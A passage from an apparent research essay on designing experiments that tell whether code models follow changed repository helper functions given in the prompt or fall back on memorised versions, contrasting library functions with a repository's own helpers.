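In the original repository, both models would write `_get_cache_dir()`. If each did so 90% of the time, the ratio of their rates would be 1, and a correct call would provide no evidence about whether a model used the supplied context or memorised knowledge.

The old call is weaker evidence of memory, because a model could guess that a function with this name takes no arguments. Researchers could estimate how often the model guesses this way by running the same test on a project it can't have seen. They should also run the task with the changed helper hidden, to check that the model writes the old call when nothing contradicts it.

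The new call shows only where that one detail came from. The model could have copied that detail from another call in the repository without reading the helper's definition, and recalled the rest of `_cleanup_cache` from training.

### From libraries to a repository's own functions

The conflict experiments use short tasks and prompts that draw attention to the relevant information. A repository-level prompt can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody points out which helpers have changed since the model was trained. A model can easily miss a definition in a long prompt, as when GPT-3.5 failed to use one that appeared 900 lines earlier. Models may therefore rely on memory more often in realistic work than they did in Ashik and colleagues' tests.

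Using library functions as substitutes for repository functions may have the opposite effect. A popular library function appears in many thousands of projects, but most repository helpers appear in only one. Models' memorised knowledge of such helpers should therefore be weaker and easier for the prompt to override, as it was for the Llama model with Olympic winners.

In a small experiment by Weng and colleagues, neither model called a changed helper in its old form when the prompt contained only the current version, which fits this expectation. Django's public functions may behave more like library functions because many other projects call them.
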